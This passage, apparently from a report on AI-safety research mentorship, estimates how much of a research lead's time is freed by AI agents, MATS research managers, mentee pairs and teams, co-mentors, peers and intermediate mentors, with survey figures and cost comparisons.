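A lead with two spare hours a week could spend them on a mentee, on an agent, or on a mentee who directs agents, but neither experiment compares these options. Chen and colleagues gave their agents a human idea once, at the start, and compared them with experienced researchers. Kirgis and colleagues deliberately gave their agents no guidance on the research and judged their work by the standard of a leading conference, which many fellows also fail to reach in ten weeks. A useful test would give all three arrangements the same number of the lead's hours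 and have independent judges compare the resulting research.

OpenAI's figures allow a rough guess at how much of a lead's time it takes to direct agents. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours and that agents completed successfully, more than half needed at least one human intervention. A lead might give agents ten such tasks a week, roughly one to two weeks of a person's work. If setting up and checking each task takes 15 minutes, and each intervention takes another 15, the lead spends at least 3.75 hours a week, plus any time spent on failed tasks. This is more than the two hours a week that a mentee takes, and a mentee could look after the agents as well. The 15-minute figures are guesses, but the estimate shows why it may be better for a lead to have mentees direct the agents. OpenAI's researchers already rely heavily on agents, which did 3.1 working days of work for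 every day of human work by mid-August 2026.

If agents take over some of the work, they will probably start with the work of the mentees who are easiest to supervise. In the earlier estimate, a lead could direct about twice as many mentees on variants of one agenda as mentees who were still looking for a question. Agents do best on variants with a clear score. The organisations that MATS interviewed expect to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years, and more people with research taste who can direct AI systems. A lead who gives the variants to agents and keeps only mentees with open questions will direct fewer mentees, even if the team produces more research.

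A programme that wants to train people has a further reason to prefer mentees to agents. A mentee who learns to choose good questions may later supervise others, which would ease the shortage of leads in a way that an agent does not. But the mentee has to do some of the choosing. A mentee who passes the lead's instructions to an agent and brings back the output may complete a good project without learning much.

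Agents also make it harder for the lead to judge the mentee, because a polished result no longer shows that the mentee understood the experiment. The lead can ask to see the instructions the mentee gave the agents and the outputs the mentee rejected. Reading a few of these takes perhaps 15 minutes per mentee each week, but it gives the lead better material for a reference letter than the finished paper does.

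## Research managers, co-mentors and peers

Research managers, other mentors, fellow mentees and postdocs can each take over part of the supervising, but the time this saves the lead depends on which part they take.

### Research managers

MATS used to offer its scholars coaching on request. Rocket and colleagues report that in summer 2023, ten of the 60 scholars used half of the 160 hours of coaching, and 11 never booked a session. The coaches rarely spoke to mentors. Two scholars with the same mentor could have different coaches, which made it hard to notice a problem the scholars shared.

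That autumn, MATS tried a different arrangement with Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher mentoring scholars in the extension phase. A member of MATS staff held a compulsory weekly check-in with each of his scholars. The staff member always asked how the project was going, what was holding it up, how much computing power the scholar was using and needed, and whether the scholar had feedback for Perez, then condensed the answers into a weekly report. Perez told MATS that the reports gave him "almost all of the value of my 1:1 check-ins" and that he wished they had started sooner.

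MATS adopted this model, which it calls research management, for the winter 2023–24 cohort. In *About my Job*, a former research manager in London describes meeting each scholar for about half an hour a week and spending roughly another hour on follow-up, such as commenting on drafts, helping with job applications and writing notes for the mentor.

The notes save time for a lead when they replace meetings. Suppose a lead has a half-hour check-in with each mentee every week and could instead read the manager's notes in five minutes, saving 25 minutes per mentee. But managers also meet most mentors every week, according to MATS. If that meeting takes half an hour, a lead with two mentees saves only 20 minutes a week, while a lead with eight saves nearly three hours.

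### How many more mentees a manager makes room for

In MATS's winter survey, mentors reported gaining a median of 4.0 productive hours from research management over the ten weeks, and a mean of 8.9. A mentee who takes two hours of a mentor's time each week takes 20 hours over the ten weeks, so the median gain would cover a fifth of the time for one more mentee, and the mean gain a little under half.

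Only about 15 mentors answered, and their gains, which total 130 hours, were very uneven. The median was four hours, so the mentors in the upper half must have averaged at least 14 hours each, enough time for about 0.7 of a mentee. Perez may have been the kind of mentor who gains most, one with regular check-ins that the notes could replace. MATS hasn't published the gains by number of scholars per mentor, which would show whether leads with large streams benefit more.

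Research management also doesn't save a lead time they would never have spent. All the mentors who answered said they could have provided some of the value of research management themselves, but 57% said they probably wouldn't have spent the time. For them, the manager mostly gave scholars extra help. A manager can even add to a lead's hours. The MATS mentor who switched from group to individual meetings did so because of feedback that came through a research manager.

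MATS argues that the benefit will show once more mentors have as many scholars as they can take. That winter, most were given fewer than they wanted, so the hours they saved could not lead to extra places. The earlier queueing example gives this some support. A lead with seven hours a week and six mentees who take an hour each is 86% busy, and a new question waits on average for as long as it takes to answer six others. If a manager saves the lead 24 minutes a week, the median gain, the wait falls to the time it takes to answer four. This helps the six, but a seventh mentee would still fill almost all of the lead's time.

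MATS's ratios don't show an effect either. MATS piloted research management with a single mentor, and by late 2026, three years later, its staff page listed at least 28 research managers. Over roughly the same period, the average number of mentees per mentor in a cohort fell by more than half. The fall has other causes, mainly the many new mentors, but MATS has evidently not used the extra support to give each lead more mentees.

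Scholars gained about 1,200 productive hours in total, far more than mentors did. The estimated gain depends on the survey question. On average, scholars said that research management had let them accomplish 14% more, but they also reported gaining 21 hours, which is only about 5% of a 400-hour programme. MATS considers the two questions functionally similar.

Daniel Filan, a senior research manager at MATS, uses a later estimate of 18% per scholar. He reasons that a manager with about six scholars adds roughly as much as one more scholar would, though he calls it plausible but not obvious that the numbers can be taken at face value. With the hours from the winter survey, the total gain for six scholars would be about 0.3 of one scholar's work.

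### What managers leave to the lead

In the blog post *What I like about MATS and research management*, a MATS staff member says that by default, mentor and scholar meet for half an hour a week and discuss only the research, while the research manager helps with everything else, from career plans to sleep. That is less than the hour a week that MATS promises fellows. If half an hour of meeting and half an hour of preparation were enough, a lead with seven hours a week could direct seven mentees, rather than the 3.5 possible at two hours each. But this only works if mentees need little help with research direction, which according to *About my Job* comes mainly from mentors, although managers can contribute more during the extension.

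The Existential Risk Alliance (ERA) tried three-way mentoring on a small scale in its 2023 fellowship, where every fellow had both a mentor, who knew the subject, and a research manager, who followed the project. Räuker and Futerman, who worked on the programme, report that most fellows found discussing the substance of their research considerably more valuable with their mentor than with their manager. Most still found these discussions with their manager somewhat useful, and for some they changed the project a good deal. The survey was anonymous, but some fellows didn't reply, so it may miss the unhappier ones.

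Several ERA fellows thought the research managers were too junior. Similarly, 40% of MATS mentors with a research manager suggested that more research experience would make the manager better at the job. But a manager with enough experience to judge research directions could probably lead a project, and such people are scarce.

Before projects started, ERA's managers also helped fellows refine their proposals and find mentors. They also spent two to five hours per fellow, in meetings and reading, clarifying how the research was meant to make a difference. If a manager took over five of the 15 start-up hours in the earlier example, the lead would have time for 2.3 mentees over ten weeks instead of 2.0. That is a larger gain than the median mentor got from research management, and it doesn't require anyone to replace the lead's advice.

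Some fellows asked ERA for more meetings with the mentor and the manager together. These would reduce the risk that a problem gets lost or softened before it reaches the lead. One half-hour meeting a month would take about seven minutes of the lead's time per mentee each week.

Helping the mentee can also conflict with informing the lead. Under the old coaching system, MATS kept coaches apart from anyone who evaluated scholars, so that scholars could safely admit to problems. A manager who writes to the mentor every week can't offer quite the same safety. *About my Job* mentions removing anything sensitive from the notes, and MATS has separate community managers for conflicts and personal difficulties, so a lead should expect the notes to leave some things out.

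Managers seem to help more when the lead is less involved. MATS found research management more helpful in the extension phase than in the main programme, largely because mentors were less engaged and scholars were expected to be more independent. Some junior scholars, however, didn't know how to use a manager. A lead with several continuing fellows can probably leave more of the fellows' routine supervision to a manager, as long as the manager takes the initiative.

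### Pairs and teams

Putting ten mentees in pairs halves the number of project meetings, as in the earlier example. Larger teams reduce the number further but need more coordination. A link is a pair of people in a team who may need to agree on something, and a team of n people has n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 links, the same count as in Kenna and Berche's model. The table shows the options for a lead with six mentees.

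| How six mentees work | Project meetings | Links between mentees on the same project |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 6 | 0 |
| Three pairs | 3 | 3 |
| Two teams of three | 2 | 6 |
| One team of six | 1 | 15 |

Putting six mentees in pairs saves three meetings and creates three links between mentees. Moving from pairs to teams of three saves one more meeting and adds three links, and merging the two teams saves another meeting but adds nine links. Most of the saving comes from the first step, which is a good reason to prefer pairs unless a project needs more people.

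Some links take more time than others. Two people who run separate experiments may need to talk once a week, while two people who edit the same code may need to talk every day. Meetings about a shared project also last longer than meetings about one person's work. Nanda, for example, planned an hour and a half for each pair.

Mentees do most of the coordinating. On some projects in the large stream that Anthropic's researchers run jointly with others, mentees hold daily stand-ups (short progress meetings) without their mentors. A 15-minute stand-up each weekday for three mentees takes 3.75 hours of their combined time a week and none of the lead's.

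The lead gets involved when the team stops working well together. One scholar in MATS's winter cohort credited a research manager with resolving "major issues with group dynamics", and another valued the manager's support for a struggling member of the stream. Research managers are probably most useful to leads whose mentees work in teams, because a quarrel between two people can hold up everyone on the project.

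### Co-mentors

Adding a second mentor to a stream doesn't double the number of mentees it can take. Suppose two mentors run four projects, each with a one-hour weekly meeting. If both attend every meeting, each spends four hours a week, as much as one mentor would alone. If each takes charge of two projects and joins the other two once a month, each spends 2.5 hours a week. Two mentors who work this way can run 1.6 times as many projects as one mentor, with each working the same hours as that mentor would.

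The Anthropic stream works more like the second arrangement, since it has primary mentors and occasional co-mentors. Its mentors also share an application process and much of their infrastructure, so they don't each have to build these for a few mentees.

Co-mentors who attend everything can still be worthwhile, because they can cover for a mentor who is away, and one may know the theory while the other knows the code. In the NYU Alignment Research Group's stream, each mentor expected to lead a separate project with a small team, while the others gave feedback when useful.

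With two mentors, each may assume that the other is doing the supervising. One scholar whom MATS quotes realised too late that one of their mentors wanted to focus on code rather than high-level questions. The scholar got along better with the other mentor, but was still mostly alone with an open-ended direction. Naming a primary mentor reduces this risk. It also gives future employers someone who can describe the mentee's work in detail.

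### Peers

Mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme for 38% of MATS's winter scholars. Half of the others chose their peers. Peers were therefore the top choice for between a fifth and a third of the cohort, depending on whether MATS counted the 15 of 61 respondents who didn't name a most valuable part.

Peers can make up for some of what a busy lead doesn't provide by answering questions about tools, reading drafts and noticing when somebody is stuck. One scholar whose mentor knew the project only at a high level said they got enough mentorship from another scholar, their research manager and conversations with the rest of the cohort. But peers can't easily tell each other which question is worth six months of work, since most of them are learning to judge this too. An employer will also give a peer's reference less weight than a lead's.

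The benefit of peers depends more on the programme than on the lead. MATS scholars shared a campus with dozens of others, and the median scholar met five potential collaborators. Scholars who took part remotely reported smaller gains. A lead who takes three mentees at a small organisation can't offer a cohort, and may have to spend more time with each mentee than a MATS mentor does.

### Postdocs and senior mentees

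In university laboratories, postdocs and older students do much of the everyday supervision. This may partly explain why postdocs added more papers than PhD students in Cook and colleagues' survey, but the survey counted people and publications and did not record who supervised whom.

A lead with such an intermediate mentor can direct more mentees if the intermediate takes over enough of the work. For example, a lead who has seven hours a week and spends two hours on each mentee can direct 3.5 mentees alone. If each intermediate looks after three mentees, and the lead spends 1.5 hours with the intermediate and half an hour on each mentee, a group takes three hours and the lead can direct seven mentees. But if the lead still spends 1.5 hours on each mentee, a group takes six hours and the lead can direct only 3.5 mentees, the same number as without intermediates.

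The intermediate therefore needs real authority over part of the project, and technical training is a natural part to hand over. The winter scholar who praised their mentor's advice on direction had learned a great deal of machine learning engineering from the mentor's collaborator. The mentor kept the job of advising on direction, which needed the most experience.

Few alignment streams have postdocs, but many have fellows in the extension phase, who already know the lead's code and way of working. A lead with two continuing fellows could ask each to look after one newcomer for the first month. This would give the continuing fellows practice in supervising, which the field needs. The newcomers would still need regular time with the lead, because a fellow with four months' experience may pass on mistakes as well as useful habits.

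### What the extra layer costs

MATS's advertisement *Research Manager* lists a salary of $130,000 to $180,000 a year for posts in Berkeley that start in January 2027. At the midpoint salary, ten weeks of a manager's time costs about $29,800, or about $5,000 per scholar with six scholars and $2,500 with twelve.

The grants that scholars and mentors in the winter survey would have accepted instead of research management total $183,810, or about $2,900 for each of the 63 scholars. By this valuation, a manager is worth their salary if they support about ten scholars. According to MATS's *Senior Research Manager*, a senior manager starts by supervising three or four managers and earns $160,000 to $200,000 in Berkeley. Adding a quarter of that salary to each manager's cost, to account for supervision, raises the break-even point to about 13 scholars.

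This comparison is rough because it sets recent pay against answers from 2024, counts people who didn't answer as valuing the service at nothing, and leaves out benefits and office space. It also attributes all of a manager's time to scholars, though managers do other work for MATS. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, assigns 10 to 15 fellows per cohort to one manager, who meets each fellow weekly, according to its *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*. That is close to the break-even figures and well above Filan's six.

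Research management is an expensive way to free leads' time. At 12 scholars per manager, the winter cohort would have needed just over five managers, costing about $156,000 for the ten weeks. That is $1,200 for each of the 130 hours that mentors gained, but those mentors valued their time at $690 an hour. The case for managers therefore depends mostly on what they do for mentees.

Intermediate mentors cost less, but using them takes more time away from research. Two hours a week on each of three mentees takes up 15% of a 40-hour week, and the mentor may be a first author with a conference deadline. A good intermediate mentor will also soon be able to lead their own stream. Keeping them as an assistant increases the lead's capacity, but the field may gain more if they leave and take on mentees directly.
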